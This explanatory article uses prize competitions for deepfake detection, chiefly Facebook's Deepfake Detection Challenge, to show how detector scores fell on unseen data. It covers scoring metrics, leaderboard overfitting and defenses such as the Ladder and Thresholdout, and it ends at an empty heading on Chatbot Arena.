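# What prize competitions for detecting synthetic media teach about safety benchmarks

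## How does a competition to detect synthetic media work?

Synthetic media are video, audio, images or text that a machine-learning model has made or altered. The best-known kind is the deepfake, which imitates a real person, for instance by putting their face on another person's body or cloning their voice. The tools that make synthetic media, called generators, are now cheap and easy to use, and too much material circulates for people to check it all by eye. Researchers therefore build detectors, which are models that score how likely an item is to be synthetic.

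Since 2015, companies, universities and research institutes have tested detectors in public competitions, at first for speech and later also for video and images. The organizers assemble real and fake items, hide which is which, and rank entrants by how well their software tells them apart. Some competitions pay prizes. The leading entries have often done worse on material that the entrants could not practise on. This matters for safety benchmarks too, which are fixed tests meant to show whether an AI system, or a tool that checks one, is safe in some respect. People who rely on these benchmarks also assume that a good score carries over to actual use.

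### What a detector takes in and puts out

A detector takes a file and outputs a number, usually between 0 and 1, where 1 means certainly fake. Zhu, Nan and Lian (2025), in *Data-Driven Deepfake Image Detection Method*, describe a contest in which the task was to return the probability that a picture of a face was a deepfake. For video, a common design finds the faces in a sample of frames, scores each face with a neural network and averages the scores.

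The network's makers train it on examples labeled real or fake, using an algorithm that adjusts the network's weights to bring its scores closer to the labels. Nobody specifies what to look for, so the network may come to depend on a blurred edge around a swapped face, or on anything else that happens to distinguish the real examples from the fake ones.

A user needs a threshold above which a score counts an item as fake. Competitions differ on who sets it. SAFE, a 2025 series on synthetic audio and video, required a verdict of real or fake on each item, so every team chose its own threshold. DeepID, a contest on forged identity documents, fixed the threshold at 0.5 for all teams. Other competitions collect only the scores. A few add a harder task, localization, in which the software must mark the altered seconds of a video or the altered region of an image.

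### One entry, from training data to prize

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge ran from December 2019 to March 2020 on Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. Entrants began with a training set of 119,154 labeled ten-second clips, about 100,000 of them fake (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*). They could add outside data if it met the rules. A sensible team trained on some of the labeled clips and held back the rest to compare its own designs as often as it liked.

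The organizers then scored each team's model on a public test set, meaning that competitors could see scores during the competition but not the clips' labels. The set held 4,000 clips, half of them fake, with 214 people who weren't in the training set. A team uploaded its code, the organizers' system ran it on the clips, and the score appeared on a leaderboard with everyone else's. The team could then make changes and try again. Participants submitted 35,109 models, according to *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), published by Meta, then called Facebook.

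After the deadline, the organizers scored the submissions on a private test set of 10,000 clips, which was reserved for final ranking or checking and gave no scores beforehand. Each team could enter two submissions, and the code had 90 hours to process all the clips on a single graphics processor. The prizes totaled $1 million, including $500,000 for first place, according to Packt's *Introducing the competition*. Under the terms in Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019), winners had to release their work as open source to collect the prize.

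In some competitions, entrants run their detectors on their own machines and submit only the results. *1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge* (Cai, Dhall and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which entrants have access to the dataset and upload a file of predictions. This spares the organizers a lot of computing, but because entrants have the test items, they can label them by eye and even train on them.

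Hopf, Timofte and colleagues (2026) admit in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* that they could not fully rule this out in their own contest, one of two on synthetic images at the NTIRE computer-vision workshop. They released the test images only 24 hours before the close and allowed one submission, then ran the top teams' code on additional images that no entrant had seen. SAFE's video contest released no data. Its system, described in *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026), cuts off network access before a model receives any clips and limits each team to three submissions a day.

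Organizers do not use "public" and "private" consistently. DeepID called its set of real identity documents private because it never released the images, but it promised daily leaderboard updates with scores on that set in *The Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (2025), so in practice it was a public test set. In SAFE, the private set contained the public one, so part of the final score came from clips for which teams had already seen their results.

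The table lists the main competitions. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Competition | Year | Medium | Organizer | Prize | Entrants submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake Detection Challenge | 2019–20 | Video | Facebook and partners | $1 million in total | Code |
| ASVspoof | Since 2015 | Speech | Group of speech researchers | – | Predictions |
| DFGC (DeepFake Game Competition) | 2021, 2022 | Face swaps | Bo Peng and colleagues | $8,000 each year | – |
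| 1M-Deepfakes | 2024, 2025 | Video with sound | Monash University and partners | – | Predictions |
| Inclusion 2024 | 2024 | Face images; video with sound | Ant Group | – | – |
| DeepID | 2025 | Images of identity documents | Idiap Research Institute and PXL Vision | Unspecified sum for first place | Code |
| SAFE | 2025 | Speech; video | Digital Safety Research Institute (sponsor) | Travel stipend (speech contest) | Code |
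| NTIRE 2026 | 2026 | Images | Research groups at the NTIRE workshop | – | Predictions; in the deepfake contest, top teams' code as well |

Few competitions offer large cash prizes. Lu and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations*, mention one other big pool, up to $500,000 in AI Singapore's Trusted Media Challenge. The DFGC figure is the reward listed on the contest's two CodaLab entry pages, *DeepFake Game Competition (DFGC) @ IJCB 2021* (2021) and *DeepFake Game Competition (DFGC) @ IJCB 2022* (2022). The Digital Safety Research Institute (2025) offered the best teams in its speech contest travel money and a chance at research grants. Most entrants elsewhere seem to have competed for a ranking and a place at a workshop.

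### How organizers turn scores into a ranking

Suppose a test has ten clips. A detector gives the four fakes scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.45 and 0.30, and the six real clips scores of 0.80, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags two fakes and one real clip.

Accuracy is the share of clips the detector labels correctly. The detector catches two of the four fakes and passes five of the six real clips, so its accuracy is seven in ten, or 70%. Accuracy depends on the mix of real and fake clips. Software that labels everything real would score 60% on these ten clips without detecting any fakes. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by averaging the share of fakes caught (50%) and the share of real clips passed (83%). The detector scores 67%, and software that labels everything real scores 50%. SAFE ranked its entrants on balanced accuracy.

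The false positive rate is the share of real items wrongly flagged as fake, here one of six, or 17%. On a platform where real uploads vastly outnumber fakes, this rate largely determines how many innocent people the detector flags.

All of these figures depend on the threshold. At 0.85 the same detector raises no false alarms, and its accuracy rises to 80%. The equal error rate avoids this dependence by using the threshold at which the false positive rate equals the miss rate. At 0.42 the detector misses one fake in four (25%) and flags one real clip in six (17%). At 0.35 it still misses one in four but flags two in six (33%). The false positive rate passes 25% between these two thresholds, so the equal error rate is 25%. With thousands of clips, the rates change in much smaller steps and meet almost exactly. Speech researchers often use this measure, including in ASVspoof.

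AUC, short for "area under the curve", needs no threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real item, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Four fakes and six real clips make 24 fake-real pairs. The fake at 0.45 scores below the real clip at 0.80, and the fake at 0.30 scores below the real clips at 0.80 and 0.40. The other 21 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. Both NTIRE contests and the detection task of 1M-Deepfakes use AUC. Hopf and colleagues chose it because a threshold that works well on one dataset may work badly on an unfamiliar one. A high AUC does not guarantee that a user will know where to set the threshold.

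Facebook's challenge scored detectors by log loss, where lower is better. The penalty for each clip is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. The fake at 0.95 gets a penalty of 0.05, the fake at 0.30 gets 1.20, and the real clip at 0.80 gets 1.61, because the detector gave only 0.20 to the correct answer. The average over all ten clips is 0.482. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693.

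This rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the detector had given that one real clip 0.99 instead of 0.80, its accuracy at the 0.5 threshold would still be 70%, but its log loss would jump to 0.78, worse than answering 0.5 every time. A team can therefore gain places by moving its detector's scores closer to 0.5, without making it better at telling fakes from real clips.

DeepID also used the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are fake, and recall is the share of fakes that are flagged. In the example, precision is two out of three and recall is two out of four, so the F1 score for fakes is 0.57. DeepID calculated F1 separately for genuine and forged documents, then averaged the two scores, weighting each by the number of documents of that type.

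### Why a score can fall on new data

Leaderboard overfitting comes from repeated scoring against the same public test set. Suppose a team uploads 200 versions of a detector to be scored on 400 public clips, and every version would get 80% right in the long run. Chance typically moves each score by about two percentage points either way. If the versions err independently, the best of the 200 will probably score between 85% and 86%. If the team keeps that version, its score will fall back to about 80% on new clips of the same kind, because the team selected it for extra points that came from luck.

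Distribution shift is a difference in kind between the data used to build a detector and the data it is later used on. For example, a detector trained on face swaps might learn to find the faint seam where the new face meets the old skin. If a newer generator draws the whole frame from scratch, there is no seam, and the detector misses the fake. Post-processing, which includes compression, resizing, blurring, re-filming and similar changes made after an item is created, can have the same effect. A messaging app that compresses a face swap may smooth the seam away.

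A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label only because of how the dataset was made. Suppose the organizers film all the real clips at 30 frames per second, while their face-swapping program writes every fake at 25. A detector can then score almost perfectly from the frame rate without learning anything about faces. If the same program made the fakes in both the public and private test sets, the score stays high on both, but it collapses on fakes from another source that run at 30 frames per second. To guard against shortcuts, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, matched the resolution, proportions and compression of their generated images to those of the real ones.

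Different checks expose each cause. Scoring the detector on a fresh sample, built by the organizers in exactly the same way as the public test set, isolates leaderboard overfitting. Shortcuts and other patterns learned in training still work on such a sample, so any drop beyond chance comes from overfitting. Swapping a suspected feature between real and fake clips tests for a shortcut. For example, if the real clips ran at 30 frames per second and the fakes at 25, the real clips can be re-encoded at 25 and the fakes at 30. A detector that depends on frame rate will now misclassify most clips, while the results of one that depends on faces should change little. If a detector passes both checks and still fails on clips from a new generator, distribution shift is the most likely explanation. An undiscovered shortcut could cause the same failure, because swapping only tests features that somebody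 has thought to suspect.

The competitions seldom provide a fresh test sample of the same kind as the public data. Lu and Ebrahimi complain that conventional benchmarks often draw test data from the same distribution as the training data, which hides distribution shift. Competition organizers have mostly tried to avoid that fault, so their private sets differ from the public ones in both the samples and the kinds of material. The private sets in Facebook's challenge and NTIRE's deepfake contest were wholly new to the entrants, and SAFE's was partly new. All three also contained kinds of material missing from the public sets, such as output from unfamiliar generators or post-processing. A gap between a team's public and private scores can therefore come from leaderboard overfitting, distribution shift or both, and the size of the gap alone does not show which.

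## What happened in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge?

The organizers of Facebook's challenge made half of the clips in the private test set themselves and found the other half on the internet. They later published the winners' scores on each half, which helps show where the leading detectors failed.

Facebook announced the contest on September 5, 2019, together with Microsoft, the nonprofit Partnership on AI and researchers from eight universities. It set aside an initial $10 million for the competition, research grants and prizes, Fortune (2019) reported. Mike Schroepfer, then the company's chief technology officer, did not think deepfakes were a big problem on its platforms yet, but he wanted to prepare before they became one. He was also frustrated that researchers put much more effort into making fakes than into detecting them, Kahn reported in *Facebook contest shows just how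 hard it is to detect deepfakes* (2020).

The contest opened on December 11 and closed on March 31, 2020. By then 2,114 teams had submitted about 17 models each. Facebook ran the final submissions on the private test set in April and May and announced the winners on June 12.

### How Facebook built the test

Nearly all earlier deepfake datasets showed fewer than 100 people, and a detector trained on so few faces may learn the faces instead of the signs of forgery. Many of the people shown had never agreed to take part. Facebook paid 3,426 actors to appear on camera, indoors and outdoors without professional lighting, and to let software alter their faces. The challenge used 960 of them. Each actor appeared in only one of the three sets, so a detector could not improve its test scores by recognizing people from training.

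Most of the fakes came from a face-swapping autoencoder, the method behind most public deepfakes at the time. It has one encoder, a network that compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and two decoders, each of which learns to redraw one person's face from such a list. Because the same encoder processes both people's faces, its numbers describe what the faces have in common, such as pose and lighting, while each decoder learns one person's features. To make a fake, the program encodes a frame of the first person and passes the result to the second person's decoder, which draws the second person's face with the first person's pose and lighting.

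Each pair of people needs its own autoencoder, which takes about a day to train on one graphics processor. The initial 857 actors could form more than 360,000 pairs, which would take one processor almost 1,000 years. Dolhansky and colleagues therefore paired people who looked alike, which also gave better swaps, and trained autoencoders for 6,683 pairs.

| | Training set | Public test set | Private test set |
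|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 119,154 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of fakes | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| Actors | 486 | 214 | 260, in the half that Facebook made |
| Face-swapping methods | Four | The same four and StyleGAN | The training set's four in the made half; others possible in the found half |
| Post-processed clips | None | About 79% | About 79%, with some new effects |

The post-processing included blurring, noise, rotation, lower resolution and moving text or pictures over the video. For the private set, the organizers added effects that were not in the public one, including a grayscale filter and two face filters of a kind popular on social media (a dog mask and a flower crown). The flower crown was the hardest overlay for the detectors, although it covers only part of the forehead. The dog mask, which hides the nose and mouth, was one of the easier ones. Flips, blurring and rotation caused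 little trouble, probably because machine-learning engineers routinely apply them to their training images.

Some clips also had a synthetic voice. The organizers did not count this as a deepfake, so they labeled a clip "real" if it had a synthetic voice but an unaltered face.

The found half contained both real videos and deepfakes. Meta also added videos that might confuse a detector, such as makeup tutorials and paintings. The public leaderboard let entrants practise against new people and new post-processing, but it contained no found clips.

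### The announced results

The best model on the public test set was 82.56% accurate. The winning model, by Selim Seferbekov, a machine-learning engineer at the mapping company Mapbox, was 65.18% accurate on the private set. It had ranked fourth on the public set, so the gap of 17 percentage points compares two different models and doesn't measure how much either one's accuracy fell.

The rankings also changed a lot. The teams that finished second to fifth had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard, so only one of the public top five finished in the final top five. However, even 37th place was within the top 2% of the field.

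It is not entirely clear what the two percentages measure. Meta calls them accuracy in its results post, but Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) describes the same figures as "average precision, a common accuracy measure for computer vision tasks". Unlike accuracy, average precision measures how well a detector ranks clips, with no threshold. One sorts the clips from most to least suspicious and notes at each fake what share of the clips so far are fake. The average precision is the mean of those shares. If the four fakes among ten clips rank first, second, fourth and sixth, the shares are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, and the average precision is 0.85.

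At the time, the trade publication Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge* included the complaint that it was "not even clear how to interpret" some of the main results. The winner's 0.65 seems more likely to be accuracy than average precision. The best models had an average precision of 0.753 on the found clips alone and did much better on the made ones, so an average precision of 0.65 over the whole set would be oddly low for the winner.

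A later experiment supports this. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) ran the winning model on 50 randomly chosen holdout clips in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, and it labeled 80% correctly. Facebook had released only the made half of the private set, so the sample probably contained no found clips. If the model's accuracy on made clips was about 80%, its overall accuracy of 65% implies roughly 50% on found clips, no better than guessing. With only 50 clips, though, the 80% could easily be off by ten points.

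Log loss avoids the problem of definition, and it decided the ranking. Seferbekov won with 0.42798, ahead of WM, a team of three graduate researchers affiliated with the University of Science and Technology of China, with 0.42842. The fifth-place score was 0.43711. About 60% of the submissions scored 0.69 or better, so the remaining 40% did no better than a program that answered 0.5 for every clip.

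### The dispute over outside data

Seferbekov had not been first in the preliminary standings. Facebook removed the top two teams from their places, saying they had used external data the rules did not allow.

The rules allowed external data if it was available to all participants at no cost and the team posted access to it on the competition's forum before the entry deadline, according to Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020). The team in first place, All Faces Are Real, had used both Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection of photographs, and face images it had assembled by hand from YouTube videos with a CC-BY license, which permits commercial use.

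According to the team, Facebook and Kaggle said it had met the conditions on external data but had broken a separate rule on the documentation winners must supply. They asked for permissions or licenses from the people in the images, but the team had none and could not identify the people. Facebook also said that some of the data "clearly appears to infringe third party rights". The team said it did not know which data Facebook meant.

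Facebook had some reason to insist on consent, since it had paid thousands of actors to get it for its own dataset. But competitors had asked about this during the contest. Seferbekov asked on the forum how the organizers would check compliance, and his question about YouTube videos went unanswered for three months. The team could reasonably have believed that a free, openly licensed and publicly posted dataset was acceptable.

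The team All Faces Are Real remained in the final standings, in seventh place with a log loss of 0.4453. Gábor Fodor, a highly ranked Kaggle competitor, called this a "semi-disqualification" and said it undermined competitors' trust.

The two demoted teams had ranked above Seferbekov, so 0.428 was the best score by an eligible entry but not the best on the private set. One of the two had trained on real faces from outside the challenge, which may have helped with clips from the internet. The final standings do not show whether it did, because they omit the score of the entry that Facebook rejected.

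### How the winning detectors worked

Seferbekov's detector took the common approach of scoring faces from a sample of frames, using a large image-recognition network, EfficientNet B7. During training he removed parts of the faces, which keeps a network from relying too heavily on one region, such as the mouth.

In his notes, a copy of which survives in kandi's *dfdc_deepfake_challenge*, the winner wrote that he classified videos frame by frame because more complex approaches had not worked as well on the public leaderboard. The public test set therefore influenced the winning detector's design as well as measuring its performance.

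The other winners varied the same approach:

- WM also scored single frames, with a network called Xception. A further model picked out the most telling parts of a face and either enlarged or hid them during training.
- NtechLab, the entry of an engineer at a Russian face-recognition company, combined several EfficientNets. It used mixup, a technique that blends two training images and their labels. A blend of 70% fake face and 30% real face, for instance, has 0.7 as its correct answer.
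- Eighteen Years Old combined networks that look at single frames with one that takes in a stretch of video, and tailored the way it merged their scores to the challenge's data.
- The Medics combined seven models, three of which processed several frames together.

The results offer modest support at best for looking at several frames. IQT, which also built a detector on the challenge's data, pointed out that a deepfake's flaws often do not appear in every frame. The Medics wrote on the GitHub page for their code, *DFDC*, that they expected multi-frame models to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of deepfake, because the models could pick up problems over time instead of specific pixel patterns. Their model came second of the five on the found clips, behind Seferbekov's, which used single frames.

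None of the best entries used traditional image forensics, such as analyzing the faint noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in every picture. Meta suggested that these techniques either don't work on compressed video or were unfamiliar to the entrants. A team of Facebook researchers also took part, though it wasn't eligible for a prize, and its final submission failed to run properly on the private set.

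Schroepfer told Kahn that Facebook would borrow ideas from the winning detector but would not use the software itself, partly because people could learn how to trick it.

### The same detectors on made and found clips

Dolhansky and colleagues published the five winners' log loss on each half of the private set. The last row shows the score for always answering 0.5.

| Team | Public rank | Whole private set | Made clips | Found clips |
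|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 |
| WM | 37 | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 |
| NtechLab | 6 | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 |
| Always 0.5 | – | 0.6931 | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |

The difference between the halves is about 50 times the difference between first and fifth place. Seferbekov's log loss of 0.198 on made clips is what a detector would get by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.82 every time. His 0.661 on found clips corresponds to a probability of 0.52. NtechLab's 0.704 corresponds to slightly less than 0.50, so a program that always answered 0.5 would have beaten it on the found clips.

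Good average scores on the clips made for the contest also hid differences in performance between groups of people. In *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021) rescored the five winning models on 4,945 of these clips, labeled with the actors' age, gender and apparent skin tone. Seferbekov's model had a log loss of 0.147 on the lightest of six skin types and 0.265 on the darkest. Four of the five models did worst on the darkest type. Facebook had tried to balance appearance across its datasets, and the winners had trained on clips of hundreds of its actors, so their performance was uneven even in familiar conditions.

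#### Fair rankings, poor probabilities

The results on the found clips look better when measured by AUC. The best models reached 0.734, which means they scored a random fake above a random real clip 73% of the time. Dolhansky and colleagues took this as evidence that training on the challenge's data lets a model generalize to real deepfakes.

Both results can hold because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while log loss depends on their values. Suppose a detector gives each of 100 fakes and 100 real clips either a high or a low score, and 70 of the fakes and 25 of the real clips get the high score. The fake scores higher in 52.5% of fake-real pairs, and the two clips tie in another 40%. Ties count half, so the AUC is 0.725 whatever the two scores are.

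Log loss also depends on the detector's confidence. The detector is right on 145 of the 200 clips, or 72.5%. If it gives every clip a score of 0.73 or 0.27, its confidence closely matches its accuracy, and its log loss is 0.59. If it uses 0.9 and 0.1 instead, its log loss improves slightly on each of the 145 clips it gets right but worsens sharply on each of the 55 it gets wrong. The overall log loss rises to 0.71, which is worse than always answering 0.5, even though the detector ranks the clips as before.

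NtechLab's entry, which had the worst log loss on the found clips, seems to have had this problem. Dolhansky and colleagues also measured precision on those clips at three levels of recall. At the middle level, which they give as 0.5 in one place and 0.3 in another, 82% of the clips that NtechLab's entry flagged were fake, compared with between 63% and 76% for the other four entries.

Someone with a few hundred labeled clips from the internet could have corrected much of the overconfidence by moving the scores toward 0.5, without retraining the network. The contest supplied no such clips, so the teams had to set their detectors' confidence using clips made for the contest, on which strong confidence was mostly justified.

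Rescaling would not have made the detectors good, however. When Seferbekov's detector was set to catch only the most obvious tenth of the fakes among the found clips, its precision was 98%. When it was set to catch nine tenths, its precision fell to 54%, meaning that nearly half of the clips it flagged were real. Flagging every clip would have given a precision of about 50% if about half of the found clips were fake, as in the private set as a whole.

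#### Why the order of the five winners reverses

Of the five teams, NtechLab ranked first on made clips and last on found ones. Seferbekov and The Medics ranked fourth and fifth on made clips but first and second on found ones. A rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for exactly opposite. The five teams' ranks on the two halves differ by 3, 1, 4, 1 and 3 places. The squares of these differences add up to 36, so the standard formula gives a rank correlation of 1 − (6 × 36)/(5 × 24) = −0.8.

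The five teams in the table were selected by their total scores, so the table can't show that detectors get worse at everyone else's clips as they get better at Facebook's. An entry that matched NtechLab on Facebook's clips and Seferbekov on found clips would have scored about 0.415 overall and won easily, but no eligible team had one. An entry that matched The Medics on Facebook's clips and NtechLab on found clips would have scored about 0.46, too poor even for the top ten. That leaves entries with nearly equal totals, and among those a better score on one half has to go with a worse score on the other. The sample is also very small. With five teams, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would turn up about once in 15 times even if the two rankings were unrelated.

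Across all the submitted models, those with higher average precision on made clips tended to have higher average precision on found clips, and those with good public results tended to have good private results. According to Kahn, Facebook's researchers took this as a sign that the same techniques would work on real deepfakes, including those made with methods the detectors had not been trained on.

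The correlation is weak support for that conclusion. Many entries had learned nothing useful and did badly on every set. Including them would produce a positive correlation even if the order among the strongest entries were largely luck. The public leaderboard was evidently useful for separating working detectors from useless ones, but it was much less help in choosing among the best few dozen, where the prizes were decided.

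## How much of the drop comes from overfitting the leaderboard?

Overfitting the leaderboard probably explains little of the drop. In Facebook's challenge, luck among tens of thousands of entries could explain about three points of the 17-point gap between the best public score and the winner's private score. Deliberately probing a leaderboard can inflate scores far more, but studies of real competitions have found little overfitting from repeated scoring.

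### The luckiest of 35,109 entries

The standard error measures how much a test score typically varies by chance. For an accuracy of p on n clips, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 82% accuracy on Facebook's 4,000 public clips, it is √(0.82 × 0.18/4,000) = 0.0061, or about 0.6 percentage points.

The top entry on a leaderboard tends to be luckier than a typical entry. If k entries are equally good and their luck is independent, the luckiest one's score will exceed its true accuracy by about the standard error times √(2 ln k). For 35,109 entries, the multiplier is 4.6 and the formula gives a gain of 2.8 points, slightly above the actual figure of about 2.5. Because the logarithm grows slowly, doubling the number of entries would add only 0.1 points. No realistic number of entries could produce a 17-point gap through this kind of luck.

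Assuming that the entries were equally good and assuming that their luck was independent both exaggerate the gain. The many submissions that did no better than guessing could not have led by luck. The serious entries were mostly similar networks trained on the same clips, and such networks tend to get the same test clips wrong. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that this similarity reduces the harm from reusing a test set.

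The calculation also assumes that teams built all their entries before seeing any scores. It therefore underestimates the gain, since teams can use each score to shape the next entry.

### How scores give away the hidden labels

Each score contains a little information about the hidden labels, and a team can combine what it learns from many scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an attack that does this without any detector:

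1. Label every clip at random, and submit many such lists.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each clip, take a majority vote of the lists that remain.

A list that survives the second step labels about 50.6% of 4,000 clips correctly. The surviving lists all have this tiny advantage, and their random errors largely cancel out in the vote. After 1,000 submissions, the vote would be right on about 61% of the public clips, compared with only about 53% for the luckiest single list. On any other clips, the vote would still be no better than a coin toss.

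The gain from this attack grows roughly with √(k/n), much faster than the gain from luck alone. About 2,400 submissions could fake a gain of 17 points over guessing. The average team in Facebook's challenge made about 17 submissions, enough to gain only a point or two. Teams also had little reason to try the attack, because the private set decided the prizes.

Analysts can also accidentally overfit the data they use to check their results. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 labeled examples for training and another 10,000, the holdout, for checking results. Each example had 10,000 features, all random numbers unrelated to the label, so no classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy. The analyst picked the 500 features that correlated best with the label in the training data, then discarded those whose correlations did not hold up in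 the holdout. A simple classifier built from the remaining features scored over 63% on the same holdout.

Seferbekov also used the public leaderboard to choose between designs, but this probably did not inflate his score much. His model's accuracy on the made clips is estimated at about 80%, close to the best public score, so most of the drop seems to have come from the found clips.

### Leaderboards that reveal less

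Kaggle limits how often teams can submit and rounds the scores it shows. According to Blum and Hardt, it typically rounded to five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop the attack they describe. With 4,000 clips, Kaggle would have to round scores to around the nearest 0.016 for the rounding to start to matter.

The Ladder, an alternative leaderboard method, shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. The Ladder also rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin. A second version doesn't require organizers to choose a margin. It compares the new entry with the team's previous best on each clip, calculates the standard error of the difference, and requires an improvement of at least that size.

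The Ladder defeats the attack because random lists soon stop beating the previous best, so the team learns almost nothing from further submissions. Blum and Hardt tested the attack with 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated the attacker's performance, while the Ladder's error was no larger than expected from the luckiest random list.

The Ladder also guarantees that, however a team chooses its entries, the error in its best displayed score is very likely to stay below a constant times (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). No leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(ln k/n), which is about the size of the luck in the best-of-many calculation.

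The Ladder's guarantee would have been weak for a competition of Facebook's size. With 35,109 entries and 4,000 clips, the expression comes to 0.17, or 17 points, before multiplying by the constant. Halving the error takes about eight times as many clips, compared with four times for a single test of one detector. Competitors also lose useful feedback, because the Ladder does not show small but real improvements or how badly a failed idea did. Extra accounts weaken the protection further, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test set must grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

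Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout takes a different approach. The analyst can use the training data freely but can query the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout. For each classifier, the program compares accuracy on the two sets:

- If the figures agree to within a threshold, it returns the training figure. The analyst learns only that the result held up.
- If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

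The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the analyst cannot work out its exact value. The method builds on differential privacy, a way to publish facts about a group while revealing very little about any one member.

The number of queries Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of classifiers that overfit the training data grows no faster than the square of that size. Under the theorem in Dwork, Feldman and colleagues' *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), handling four times as many overfitting classifiers therefore takes roughly twice as many holdout examples. In the experiment with random features, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result, but its threshold was 0.04, so a reported accuracy could be off by four points.

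Thresholdout would be awkward to use in a deepfake competition. A large network can learn to label its training clips almost perfectly, so most entries would fail the comparison and quickly use up the budget. An error of several points would also make the scores useless for ranking the leading teams.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

Most Kaggle competitions randomly split one pool of test items into a public and a private part, so comparing scores on the two parts isolates leaderboard overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) makes this comparison for 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

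Kaggle had scored 34 of the competitions by accuracy. In 29 of them, the average difference between public and private accuracy was no more than about two points, and the public average was about as likely to be the higher one as the private average. The other five had larger gaps, but also obvious problems. One had not split its data randomly, and the other four had very small test sets, including one with 90 public items and one whose data came from seven people.

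An average over all entries might hide overfitting among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top tenth of entries by public score. Any overfitting among them was typically less than one point. Of the four largest competitions scored on accuracy, the closest in scale to Facebook's was one on recognizing spoken words, with 3,171 public clips and 24,263 submissions. Its leading entries did slightly better on the private data than on the public data.

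The study does not completely rule out overfitting. In most of the four largest competitions, public and private scores differed more often than a random split would explain, especially among the leading entries. Similarities between the entries' models could explain some of this, because the statistical test assumed a separate random split for each entry. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least about 10,000 test items, more than twice the size of Facebook's public set. The evidence is also weaker for log loss, the metric Facebook used. Only 15 of the competitions used its two-class version, and the researchers could not calculate the uncertainty in those scores from Kaggle's data.

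Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for why repeated scoring does so little harm. If competitors use the leaderboard only to check whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best score, they are in effect applying the Ladder algorithm themselves.

The evidence from automated tuning is more mixed. A tuning program tries many settings for a model, scores each on the same validation data and keeps the best. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from this reuse in about 60% of runs and some in the rest.

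#### The rebuilt ImageNet test

Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took the images from the same website and a similar period, and followed the original labeling instructions. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures, with 2,000 new images. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images.

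Recht and colleagues divided such a drop into the parts caused by adapting models to the old test, by differences between the old and new kinds of data, and by chance. With 10,000 images, chance could account for only about one point. To separate the other two parts, they compared older models with newer ones, which had benefited from more years of tuning on the old test. If overfitting had caused the drop, the newer models should have dropped more.

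Models that scored higher on the original ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests generally lost less accuracy on new versions of those tests. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the models, each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one, and each extra point on CIFAR-10 to 1.69. The models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

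*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) gives one reason why the new test might be harder. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by the share of labelers who agreed that a picture showed, say, a goldfish. But a handful of labelers gives only a rough estimate of that share, so some unclear pictures will score well by luck. Two sets can therefore have the same measured agreement even though one contains more unclear pictures. As a result, a careful replication can introduce a distribution shift that looks like overfitting.

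### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

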